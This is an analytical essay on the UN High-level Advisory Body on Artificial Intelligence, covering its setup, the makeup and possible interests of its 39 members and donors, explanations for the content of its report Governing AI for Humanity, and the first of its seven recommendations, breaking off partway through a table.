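# The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence: its members and its report, Governing AI for Humanity

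## How the Advisory Body was set up and how it worked

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was a group of 39 people whom the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened on 26 October 2023 to advise on the international governance of AI. It sat for about a year and produced two reports, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. The interim report, published in December 2023, set out principles and possible functions of international governance. The final report, published on 19 September 2024, made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund for countries that lack the means to use AI.

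The Advisory Body had no power to bind anyone, and the argument about it concerns who sat on it. The official list, the UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), includes executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are frontier developers, meaning companies that build some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. It also includes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a funder of AI safety research, alongside ministers, officials, academics and rights advocates. One suspicion is capture, meaning that the companies steered a public body towards their own interests. Another is that people worried about human extinction pulled a UN process away from poverty and discrimination. The members were aware of the first problem, and in the final report they ask how stakeholders can take part in governing AI "without undermining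 the public interest" when a handful of private developers hold so much wealth and decision-making power.

Both suspicions rest on the assumption that the body's membership explains what its report says. How much the membership can explain depends partly on what the UN had already decided before the members joined.

### From the 2020 proposal to the launch

In the UN's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, published on 12 June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, Guterres announced that he would set up a "multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation". He gave three reasons: developing countries were largely absent from the main forums on AI, more than 160 sets of AI principles existed with no common platform to connect them, and public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee the technology. Four years later, *Governing AI for Humanity* identified gaps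 in representation, coordination and implementation. The first two gaps are nearly the same as the Roadmap's first two reasons, so at least that part of the report owes little to the choice of members in 2023.

The UN had also brought together a similar mix of interests before, at a round table on AI held before it wrote the Roadmap. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, was one of the round table's "champions", and the participants included Tallinn's Cambridge centre, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with many governments and UN agencies. The Roadmap proposed a body made up of member states, UN entities, "interested companies", universities and civil society groups, but the members of the 2023 Advisory Body were individuals who formally represented only themselves.

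The plan for the Advisory Body took shape in mid-2023, amid public alarm about generative AI. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, Guterres (2023) told journalists on 12 June that the world must take seriously the developers who compared AI's dangers to nuclear war, but that their warnings must not distract from the harm that hate and lies online were already doing. The same day, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023), he backed a proposal by some AI executives for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. OpenAI's version could restrict the deployment of AI systems, vet compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. China Daily (2023) reported Guterres as saying that he would create an advisory body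 "to seriously prepare" the UN's possible initiatives, and that he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA.

A month later Guterres addressed the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed two other expected briefers: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Guterres later appointed to the Advisory Body. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres mentioned "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" and welcomed calls from some states for a new UN entity on AI. He called the planned advisory board "a first step".

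By the launch in October, the emphasis had shifted to AI's potential benefits. Guterres, in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, began with how AI might help developing economies and advance the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030. He then discussed disinformation, bias and surveillance, and briefly mentioned "a host of doomsday scenarios". He gave the members three subjects to address by the end of the year: international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and ways to use AI to speed up the SDGs. Their work was to feed into the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that governments were preparing for a UN summit in September 2024.

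Three speeches to three audiences are weak evidence of a change of mind, and a press briefing on disinformation will naturally focus on disinformation. Still, the members' oral brief on their first day included a separate task on development but none on extreme risk.

The UN also came late to AI governance, which many governments were already working on. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* describes those months as a global competition for leadership over AI regulation. The European Union was finishing its AI Act and China was promoting its own governance initiative. The G7 had started a process on AI, the United States issued an executive order, and Britain gathered governments at Bletchley Park to sign a declaration on AI safety. These efforts had not offered the UN a role, and an advisory body with members from every region gave it grounds to claim one.

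### Terms of reference and selection

The terms of reference, reprinted as an annex to the final report, set the Advisory Body's membership at 38 people from governments, the private sector, civil society and academia, "as well as a member Secretary". An earlier UN page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, had described a smaller body of "up to 32 experts". The member secretary is almost certainly Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, because his is the 39th name on the UN's list and the only one without a country beside it.

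The Secretary-General chose the members from people nominated by member states or through a public call. The UN announced the call on 9 August and accepted nominations, including self-nominations, until 31 August, according to *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body* (Moreira, 2023), which forwarded the announcement to a mailing list on internet rights. The UN's call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, said nominees would be judged on their "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute", broad criteria that gave him wide discretion.

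The UN's summary of the project puts the number of nominations at over 2,000. A set of draft slides from the Advisory Body, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, gives a figure of more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. On either count, roughly one candidate in fifty got a place. The Secretary-General could therefore have formed many quite different bodies from the same pool, and chose to include both three frontier developers and their critics.

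The terms required balance by gender, age, region and area of expertise. They did not fix a share of seats for any sector and included no rule on conflicts of interest. Members served "in their personal capacity", so a Google executive did not represent Google or commit it to anything. The terms also provided for two co-chairs and an executive committee on which "all stakeholder groups" would have a seat. The private sector was one of the four groups, so the terms guaranteed it a place in the leadership.

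Two clauses in the terms affected what the members could recommend. Under the first, the second report, due by 31 August 2024, "may provide detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency. This wording made the recommendations optional, and the members treated them that way. They discussed an agency but declined to recommend one for the time being. The second clause required the Advisory Body to respect the UN's existing organisation and, beyond the UN, "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" in governing AI. The terms list industry prerogatives alongside those of states but do not define them. On a plain reading, the clause required the members to leave alone some of what companies already decided for themselves.

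Any explanation that attributes the modest institutions in the final report to its corporate members has to account for these clauses. The terms use the future tense for choosing the members, which suggests that UN officials wrote most of the text before the members arrived (the figure of 38 was probably added later, since the earlier plan was for 32). Companies could still have pressed their case with the UN before October 2023, but the question then is whether they influenced the drafting of the mandate, not the members' discussions. The terms give no information about that drafting.

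The Advisory Body's terms required donors to fund it, rather than the regular UN budget, and the UN appealed publicly for contributions to the body and its secretariat. The UN was still seeking funds after the launch. In a November 2023 project application, hosted on UNDP's trust fund website (UNDP, 2023), it promised a final report by July 2024. Most of the donors whom the members thank on the report's last page are governments.

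### A year of meetings and drafts

The Advisory Body moved quickly by UN standards. Its members first met online at the launch, and then in person in New York on 7 and 8 December 2023. The UN (2023) announced the interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), on 21 December. The members divided up the subject through working groups and cross-cutting themes, which are covered in an annex to the interim report. The working groups held more than 40 meetings over the year, according to the slides.

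The Advisory Body consulted some 2,000 people throughout the first half of 2024. Its members met again in Geneva from 11 to 13 March and in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. Between meetings, they held more than a hundred virtual discussions, according to the final report. *AI Governance Day*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, calls Singapore the "third and final meeting". The UN says that the final report took under three months to produce, so the members did not all meet in person while the text was being finalized. At a press conference on 27 August, recorded in UN Geneva's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024), the Advisory Body said that the report would be published in mid-September. It came out on 19 September, three days before heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact.

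The body had 39 part-time members and a few weeks for drafting, so much must have depended on the people who prepared the text between meetings. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, which is a frontier AI developer. The co-rapporteurs were Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center. A UN rapporteur prepares or presents a body's report, but the terms of reference do not mention the post. The list of members in the final report marks the chairs and rapporteurs but not the executive committee, and it does not show who drafted which chapter.

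The Advisory Body's secretariat was in the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, whose head, Gill, was also a member of the body. His office ran the two expert surveys that the members commissioned and drew up the invitation lists from its own contacts and theirs. The office, or at least the UN Secretariat, also had a stake in the outcome, because the report's seventh recommendation is to create an AI office in the Secretariat that would report to the Secretary-General. Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) says that the organisation, which works on human rights and digital policy, "closely supported" the 39 members throughout the process.

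### What "majority consensus" means

A note at the front of the final report describes the text as "a majority consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". "Majority consensus" is an odd phrase, because in UN practice consensus usually means that nobody objects strongly enough to demand a vote, whereas a majority implies that some members were outvoted. The note does not specify how large the majority had to be or whether the members ever voted.

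The report's seven annexes cover the members, the terms of reference, the consultations, the expert discussions, the two surveys and the abbreviations, and none includes a record of a vote or a dissent. Disagreement is visible in only a few places. In a passage on AI's social effects, "some Advisory Body members" are said to believe that AI trained on one person's data and acting as that person's main conversation partner could be a turning point for human beings. In the conclusion, the members say they hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and decided to pursue both.

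Other procedures would have left a fuller record. For the scientific panel the UN later created, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could attach dissenting footnotes to the annual report and amend its language by a two-thirds majority. Rules like these would at least let readers see which sentences were disputed.

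Under the Advisory Body's rule, a member's name on the report is weak evidence of that member's view on any particular point. Tallinn may have argued unsuccessfully for stronger language on extreme risk, or he may have been content with the final wording, and readers can't tell which from the report. Nor can they tell whether the executives were content with the wording on corporate power. Linking a member to a passage requires other evidence, such as earlier drafts or what members wrote and said in their own names.

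### Three kinds of concern

Some passages in Governing AI for Humanity address frontier risk, and others address development concerns. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI systems, including loss of human control over them. The members name the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems" as a possible reason to create a stronger international agency. Development concerns are worries that poorer countries lack the skills, computing power, data and money to use AI or to influence how others govern it. For example, Governing AI for Humanity reports that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models is in a developing country.

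Much of the final report concerns neither runaway machines, the worry usually attributed to rich countries, nor being left behind, the worry usually attributed to poor ones. It also covers rights and security concerns, including discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and military use of AI, and the members urge governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. A tally with only two categories would have to drop such passages or count them as development because they are not about extinction, and would then overstate how far the needs of poorer countries crowded out everything else. In June 2023, Guterres drew a different contrast, between developers' existential warnings and the hate and lies already spreading online.

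The three kinds also overlap, so a passage or a person may count under more than one heading. The members want controls to keep powerful and potentially autonomous AI systems away from terrorists, which is a security concern and, if the systems are capable enough, a frontier risk. The proposed global fund would pay for shared computing power in poorer countries and also for tools to test whether models are safe. Nighat Dad, a member who runs a digital rights organisation in Pakistan, could speak with equal authority on rights and development.

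## The members and the donors

Suspicion about the Advisory Body centres on a few of its 39 members, chiefly the technology executives and Jaan Tallinn. Most of the others were academics or officials. The United Nations' web page *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* gives a short biography of each member, and the members can be counted by main affiliation, meaning the post listed beside each name.

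### Affiliations

| Main affiliation | Members | Number | Range if borderline cases move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Abramova, Benanti, Dignum, Ema, Hall, Krause, Martinez Posse, Myllymäki, Ndiaye, Nelson, Ramlal, Ruttkamp-Bloem, Schaake, Zeng, Zhang | 15 (38%) | 14–18 (36–46%) |
| Governments, parliaments, courts and the UN | Al Olama, Al-Abdulkarim, Aranha, Artigas, Christmann, Gill, He, Ko, Thigo, Viveros | 10 (26%) | 7–10 (18–26%) |
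| Companies and similar organisations | Balicer, Bremmer, Crampton, Kitano, Manyika, Murati, Rajani | 7 (18%) | 5–9 (13–23%) |
| Foundations, civil society and independent work | Birhane, Dad, Dhar, Farahat, Harfoush, Sharma, Tallinn | 7 (18%) | 4–11 (10–28%) |

Nine of these placements are debatable. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim sits in Saudi Arabia's Shura Council but is also an assistant professor of computer science. Abeba Birhane advises the Mozilla Foundation and teaches at Trinity College Dublin. Ran Balicer helps run Clalit, Israel's largest healthcare organisation, which treats patients and does not sell AI, and he is also a tenured professor. Ian Bremmer runs a consultancy, but his biography calls him an independent political scientist. Marietje Schaake spent ten years in the European Parliament and now works on policy at Stanford and advises several non-profits. The list describes Sharad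 Sharma and Tallinn as co-founders of non-profits, but both also invest in start-ups. Carme Artigas left the Spanish government during the mandate, and Amandeep Singh Gill was the UN's envoy.

However these nine are classified, no sector has a majority and companies have less than a quarter of the seats. The company share also depends on which business ties are counted. Only five members worked for businesses that develop AI or electronics (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and the start-up Collinear AI), and three, or 8% of the body, worked for frontier developers. The share is higher if business interests count as well as jobs. Andreas Krause co-founded LatticeFlow, which works on trustworthy AI, and Seydina Moussa Ndiaye has been a software entrepreneur for more than ten years. Eleven members had a stake in a business or a job in one, including Krause, Ndiaye, Sharma and Tallinn. Counting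 Wendy Hall and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who advise companies, would bring the total to 13, a third of the body.

Ties to governments were even more common. Besides the ten officials, at least ten members advised a government or sat on a state committee, according to the United Nations biographies. For instance, Arisa Ema was on Japan's AI Strategy Council, Schaake advised a vice-president of the European Commission, and Yi Zeng and Zhang Linghan served on Chinese expert committees. James Manyika of Google was vice chair of the committee that advises the US president on AI. So about half of the members had an official role, though a seat on an advisory committee is a much weaker tie than a ministerial post.

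At least 13 of the members had already worked with or for the UN system, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI or another international organisation. Ruttkamp-Bloem led the group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Zeng and Al-Abdulkarim were members. Virginia Dignum and Tallinn had both been on the European Commission's expert group on AI. If parts of the final report resemble earlier documents of this kind, one reason may be that some of the same people helped write both.

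Two members changed jobs during the body's mandate. The UN list of October 2023 lists Artigas as a serving secretary of state and Nazneen Rajani as a lead researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The later page lists Artigas as a former secretary of state and Rajani as founder and chief executive of Collinear AI, which helps businesses adopt open-source language models. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer for the whole mandate. She announced her departure on 25 September 2024, six days after the final report came out, and later founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. None of these moves changed the number of members from frontier developers while the body was preparing the report.

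### Region and gender

The UN list gives a country for every member except Gill. Of the others, 14 came from the UN's Western European and Others Group (WEOG), which includes western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. Eleven came from Asia and the Pacific, six from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. This is a fairly even spread for a UN body, and WEOG's 37% is well short of a majority.

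The regional totals change if members are sorted by employer. Manyika is listed under Zimbabwe, Murati under Albania, Birhane under Ethiopia, Rajani under India and Maria Vanina Martinez Posse under Argentina, but all five worked for organisations in WEOG countries. Moving them raises that group's total to 19 of 38, or half. Only three members are listed under the United States, but nine worked for American organisations. The nine include all three members from frontier developers, none of whom is listed under the United States. Manyika and Murati are two of the three, and the other, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, is listed under New Zealand.

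Nationality still matters, because someone who grew up in a poorer country may well know its problems better than a colleague who did not. Manyika, for example, took his first degree at the University of Zimbabwe. But he did not depend on a Zimbabwean institution for his job or his computing power, and development concerns are largely about institutions that lack these resources. Counting members by nationality therefore overstates how many worked under the conditions that the report is meant to change.

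The body had 20 women and 19 men. Each pair of leaders, the co-chairs and the co-rapporteurs, consisted of one woman and one man.

### Seats and positions of influence

Frontier developers had 8% of the seats and one of the two co-chair positions. People from companies held half of the four named posts but only 18% of all seats. These two were Manyika and Bremmer, whose companies differ in that Bremmer's sells political analysis, not AI. Artigas, an official, and Schaake, a university-based policy expert, held the other two posts. Nobody who worked in Africa, Asia or Latin America held any of the four.

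A chair can usually influence the agenda, decide when to end a discussion and sum up what a group has agreed. No minutes are public and the terms of reference don't describe the chairs' powers, so it is unknown how much of this Manyika did. He also shared the role with Artigas, whose government work included Spain's charter of digital rights. The imbalance in the leadership is a reason to check the text more closely for company influence, but it does not show there was any.

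Manyika is also hard to characterize by his employer alone. At Google he is responsible for research, technology and society, including the company's most ambitious work in AI and computing. He previously chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's economic research arm, and President Obama made him vice chair of the White House's Global Development Council. He has a doctorate from Oxford, where he worked on AI and robotics. An emphasis on development in the final report would be as consistent with his background as with that of any member from a poorer country.

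Crampton's and Murati's jobs were quite different from his and from each other's. Crampton is a lawyer who leads Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's internal rules and takes part in debates about new laws and standards. Earlier, she spent seven years helping heavily regulated customers in Australia and New Zealand move to cloud computing. Her professional interest and Microsoft's commercial interest in how AI rules fit together across borders are both clear. Murati is an engineer who had worked on cars at Tesla. At OpenAI, she ran the research, product and safety teams and oversaw the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Of the three, she was the most closely involved in building frontier models.

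### Philanthropists and AI safety

Two members, Tallinn and Vilas Dhar, are known for giving money away, but only Tallinn is an AI safety funder.

Tallinn became known as a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute as well as the Cambridge centre. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his grants in 2024 came to $51 million. That exceeded his $42 million commitment for the year, which he had set at 20,000 times the lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether.

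Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In its 2025 round, 12 evaluators scored the applications, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each and made some final adjustments. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, some conditional on matching donations from others. The largest grants included $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how advanced AI will develop, and $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a breakdown based on the websites of the 89 recipients, attributes 86% of the money to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

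The round also had a track for fairness. Its evaluators recommended $1.8 million, about 5% of the total, including money for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University. Across all its tracks, the round recommended $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the group that suggested dissenting footnotes for the UN's scientific panel, and $400,000 for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. These grants came after the final report, so they can't have affected it, but they show that a funder's views can reach the UN through organisations that advise it, even if the funder has no seat.

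Tallinn both invests in AI and criticizes it. His UN biography mentions that he was an investor director of DeepMind, now part of Google, but does not mention Anthropic, a frontier developer that competes with OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, according to the entry *Anthropic* on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement. Anthropic (2021) announced in May of that year that the round had raised $124 million.

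By May 2026 the company's valuation had reached $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). At that valuation, a 0.01% stake would be worth about $97 million, nearly twice Tallinn's grants for 2024. The valuation was far lower when the Advisory Body met, and the UN's publications don't make clear whether he still held shares then. His interests may also have conflicted, since strict international rules could please him as a funder of safety work but cost him money as an investor.

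Dhar is president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to his United Nations biography, the foundation works for a "thriving, equitable, and sustainable future for all", and he focuses on human equity in a world with AI. He also advised the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. His biography doesn't mention extinction, loss of control or other frontier risks, whereas Tallinn's refers directly to existential and catastrophic risks. It describes the foundation's aims but doesn't list its grants, some of which may concern safety. Still, on this evidence Dhar belongs with the members concerned about development and rights. Tallinn was the only philanthropist on the body known for funding work on frontier risk.

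### Members who signed the extinction statement

Like funding, a signature on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a sign of concern about frontier risk. The one-sentence statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The centre, a non-profit that Tallinn's 2025 round also supported, published it on 30 May 2023, five months before the Advisory Body began work. The centre checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

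At least four of the 39 members signed: Manyika, Murati, Tallinn and Zeng. Crampton's name does not appear with theirs, but two of her senior colleagues at Microsoft, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, signed. Two of the three members from frontier developers signed, compared with at least two of the other 36.

This overlap makes it hard to treat companies and safety advocates as opposing camps. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the same sentence as their critics. If the final report has a strong passage on loss of control, a reader could credit it as easily to the executives as to Tallinn. Some critics of the industry suspect that talk of extinction suits the companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from present harms. On that view, there would be no difference between the companies' influence and the safety advocates' influence.

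A signature is also weak evidence of a member's views on policy. The statement was kept short so that people who disagreed on other matters could support it, and it did not ask for a treaty, an agency or a pause. Someone could sign it and then argue within the Advisory Body that a new agency was premature. The lack of a signature does not mean a member was indifferent, since many may never have considered signing.

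Zeng is the hardest of the four to classify because his work spans frontier risk, development, and rights and security. He directs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded the Center for Long-term AI, and leads one network on AI for the SDGs and another on military AI and arms control.

### Who paid, and what was disclosed

The last page of the final report lists 14 donors of "financial and in-kind contributions". Eleven are governments: the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The others are the European Union, the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie (a group of French-speaking states) and the Omidyar Network Fund (a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder). The list does not include any AI company or the governments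 of the United States and China.

This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of capture, in which companies pay for a report and get the one they want, but it does not rule out subtler versions. Google is not on the donor list even though one of its senior executives co-chaired the body for a year, so the body evidently did not count members' time as a contribution. For companies that could easily afford a donation, a well-informed executive's time and access may have been worth more.

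If the donations are evidence of anyone's influence, it is that of governments. Ten of the eleven donor governments, all but the Czech Republic, had a national among the members, and Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates each had a serving official or legislator. No government in Africa or Latin America appears as a donor. The UN had already chosen the members when it was still looking for money, so the donations don't show that governments bought seats. Governments may have given because their nationals were taking part, or because they wanted the UN to have a role in AI.

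The list of donors gives no amounts. A state that lent a meeting room would appear on it the same way as one that paid most of the secretariat's salaries. Without figures, nobody outside the UN can tell whether the body depended on one or two donors, and so which donors it had most reason not to displease.

Disclosure about the members is just as limited. Their biographies are short professional summaries, and neither these nor the final report include declarations of interests. Some business ties appear in passing. Krause's company is named, while Sharma's biography mentions more than two dozen investments without identifying any. No shareholdings are listed for the executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, who may well have held stock or options in their employers. The UN may have collected such information privately, but readers of the report cannot check which members stood to gain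 or lose from a recommendation.

### Five explanations of the report

At least five explanations of the report's content fit what is known about the members and donors: company influence, pressure from safety advocates, the priorities of members who worked on development and rights, the role of the secretariat, and the members' sense of what governments would accept. More than one may be true, but they lead to different expectations about the text.

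If companies steered the report, it would probably require little of them. Reporting of accidents would be voluntary, there would be no licences or limits on compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI models), and companies would get seats in the new institutions. The report would also rarely criticise their power, but the members write in their conclusion that leaving governance to "a few developers, or the countries that host them" would be deeply unfair. Companies could still have accepted this criticism, because it imposes no duties on them.

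The larger difficulty is that nobody can assume what the companies wanted. In 2023 OpenAI itself proposed an international agency with the power to restrict the deployment of AI systems. If the report had recommended one, critics could have called that capture too, arguing that heavy regulation keeps out smaller competitors. Since capture could explain either outcome, the lack of a strong agency is not evidence of it by itself. Testing the theory would require knowing each company's position before the report came out.

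Pressure from safety advocates should have made frontier risk prominent in the report, with an early discussion of loss of control and a proposal for an agency with powers of inspection, or at least firm criteria for creating one. The members do list signs of "superintelligence" among the possible reasons to start talks on an agency, but they note that today's systems do not show it. A determined minority may have won that sentence as a concession, or a majority may have thought it harmless because it commits nobody to anything. Better evidence of pressure would be a passage on extreme risk that grew between drafts, or one that closely followed something Tallinn or Zeng had already written.

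According to their biographies, at least 18 members had worked on development, human rights, privacy, accountability or arms control, including Manyika and Zeng, who also signed the extinction statement. Under a rule of "majority consensus", a group this large ought to have considerable influence. The report should then offer poorer countries money, computing power and training, and treat human rights law as binding on everyone. But the development and rights members might want different things. A digital rights lawyer may care most about banning certain uses of AI, while an adviser to an African government may care most about access to it. A report with a generous fund and few prohibitions would suggest that development concerns had prevailed over rights.

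The secretariat is easy to overlook because only one name on the list, Gill's, comes from it. Gill had been executive director and co-lead of the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in 2018 and 2019, before the UN published its Roadmap, so he had worked on these questions for years when most of the members arrived. If his office shaped the text, the report should stay close to earlier UN documents, emphasize coordination and the SDGs, and give new tasks to the UN Secretariat. The proposal for an AI office in the Secretariat fits that pattern well. But members who believed in the UN could have proposed the office without prompting, and the Secretary-General was always likely to appoint such people.

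The last explanation is that the members wrote what they thought governments would accept. About half of them had some official role and would have had a good idea of the limits. If so, the proposals should be cheap and voluntary, avoid blaming particular countries, and leave anything contentious for later. The members' treatment of an agency is consistent with this, since they add that any decision to begin a formal process would "naturally" lie with member states. They also admit that they wondered whether to stick to what seemed feasible, which is the most direct evidence for any of the five explanations, although they say they chose ambition as well.

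A list of names cannot show which explanation is right, partly because the explanations predict some of the same results. Cautious companies, a secretariat protecting the UN's existing bodies, and members who expected governments to reject a strong agency could each explain a report that doesn't propose one. A fund for poorer countries would please the members who worked on development, the many governments that would benefit from it, and any company that hoped to sell them computing power. The same person can also count as evidence for several explanations. Manyika fits four of the five, as an executive, a signatory of the extinction statement, a former adviser on development and an adviser to the US government.

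The members' backgrounds may reflect what the UN already wanted. Guterres chose the members and had also given them a task on the SDGs. If he preferred people who would take that task seriously, both the membership and the report's emphasis on development would follow from his priorities, and the link between them would be weak evidence of the members' own influence. The UN also seems to like a broad mix of backgrounds. The 40 members of the Scientific Panel, which followed from the Advisory Body's recommendation, likewise come from academia, companies, civil society, government and international organisations (Minkara, 2026).

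There is also only one Advisory Body, so nobody can observe what 39 other people would have written under the same instructions. Comparing it with other expert groups can help a little, as can comparing its drafts. The same 39 people produced both the interim and the final report, so a change in membership can't explain the differences between them.

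## The seven recommendations

The final report's recommendations, unlike its general statements about AI, would cost money and give people work to do, so they are a better guide to the members' priorities. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI based them on its view that the world has plenty of AI principles but three gaps in how it governs the technology. Many countries have no part in the main agreements (representation), the agreements may not fit together (coordination), and too little happens as a result of them (implementation).

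### The 118 missing countries

To measure the gap in representation, the members counted how many of seven international AI initiatives each of the UN's 193 member states had joined. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 68 were party to at least one, and 118 (61%) were party to none. The 118 include 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western European and Others Group.

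The sample consists of the AI principles of the OECD and the G20 (both 2019), the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024). All seven involve governments, span more than one region and come from outside the UN. The members call them prominent but do not explain why they chose these over others that fit the same description.

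The choice of initiatives strongly affects the result. One of the seven is a statement by G7 ministers, so no more than seven countries could have joined them all. Leaving out regional bodies excludes the African Union, whose ministers endorsed an AI strategy in 2024. Leaving out the UN excludes the most inclusive text, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Every UN member state took part in adopting it, as Kerry (2024) pointed out in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*, a Brookings Institution commentary on a leaked draft. Including it would reduce the number of missing countries to zero or close to it. Latin American and Caribbean countries have also acted on the recommendation by expressly aligning themselves with UNESCO's principles in a joint declaration, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

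Kerry's other example is the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, 53 nations that had endorsed the G7's principles and code of conduct for AI developers by 2 May 2024. The sample includes the statement by ministers of the seven G7 countries but omits this larger group. Timing can't explain the omission, because the sample includes the Seoul declaration, which came three weeks later. The sample also has no agreement on military AI, such as the political declaration that the United States launched in February 2023, which appears in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Yet the members name armed conflict among the subjects that the main initiatives neglect.

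The members disclose most of this in their footnotes, where they list the UN texts they excluded and concede that the seven initiatives are "not always directly comparable". The United Nations' press release, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), describes the sample less carefully as "seven recent prominent AI governance initiatives", omitting the qualification that all of them came from outside the UN.

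Leaving the UN out of the count tends to make the UN look like the remedy. But the finding holds up fairly well, because 65 countries would remain outside even if all 53 members of the Friends Group had been among the 118. The UNESCO text is also a set of ethical principles, and endorsing it did not give any government a say at Bletchley Park or Seoul, where a few dozen states discussed the safety of the most capable models. Most African countries had no part in those discussions, however participation is counted.

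The figure doesn't show why a country is missing. Some countries may have wanted to take part but been left out, while others may never have asked. Absence is sometimes a choice, since Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the ministerial one from Seoul six months later. Several of the initiatives accept new supporters, but the members doubt that this will widen participation fast enough.

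Kerry objects mainly to the inference. He argues that the G7 countries went first because they had the most advanced AI industries, and that small groups of like-minded states move faster than 193 governments with very different interests. The members accept that selectivity was "understandable at an early stage", but answer that rules covering only some countries encourage developers and governments elsewhere to cut corners, so wide membership matters for effectiveness as well as fairness. That argument applies well to a dangerous model that a company could train anywhere, but less well to rules on, say, hiring software, which each country can enforce at home.

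### Coordination and implementation

The members find the coordination gap both between international initiatives and within the UN. They list 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding treaties or similar texts on subjects such as human rights, trade and labour. Another 29 documents deal specifically with AI, none of them binding. Each UN agency answers to a different ministry in national capitals (UNESCO to education and culture, ITU to telecommunications), so no agency sees the whole subject.

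Implementation is partly a problem of accountability, since governments and companies make promises that nobody checks. It is also a problem of means, since some countries that would like to use AI lack resources such as trained people, compute and data. The recommendations do far more about means than about accountability. All seven proposed arrangements are voluntary, even though the members complain in their summary that compliance "often rests on voluntarism".

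### How each recommendation would work

| Recommendation | Who acts | Who pays | Nearest thing to a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | 30–50 volunteer experts | No budget given; UN bodies supply staff | None; its findings are advice |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Governments, with companies and civil society | No budget given; meets alongside existing UN events | Voluntary sharing of serious incidents |
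| 3. Standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies, civil society, panel members | No budget given; the AI office helps | A register of existing standards |
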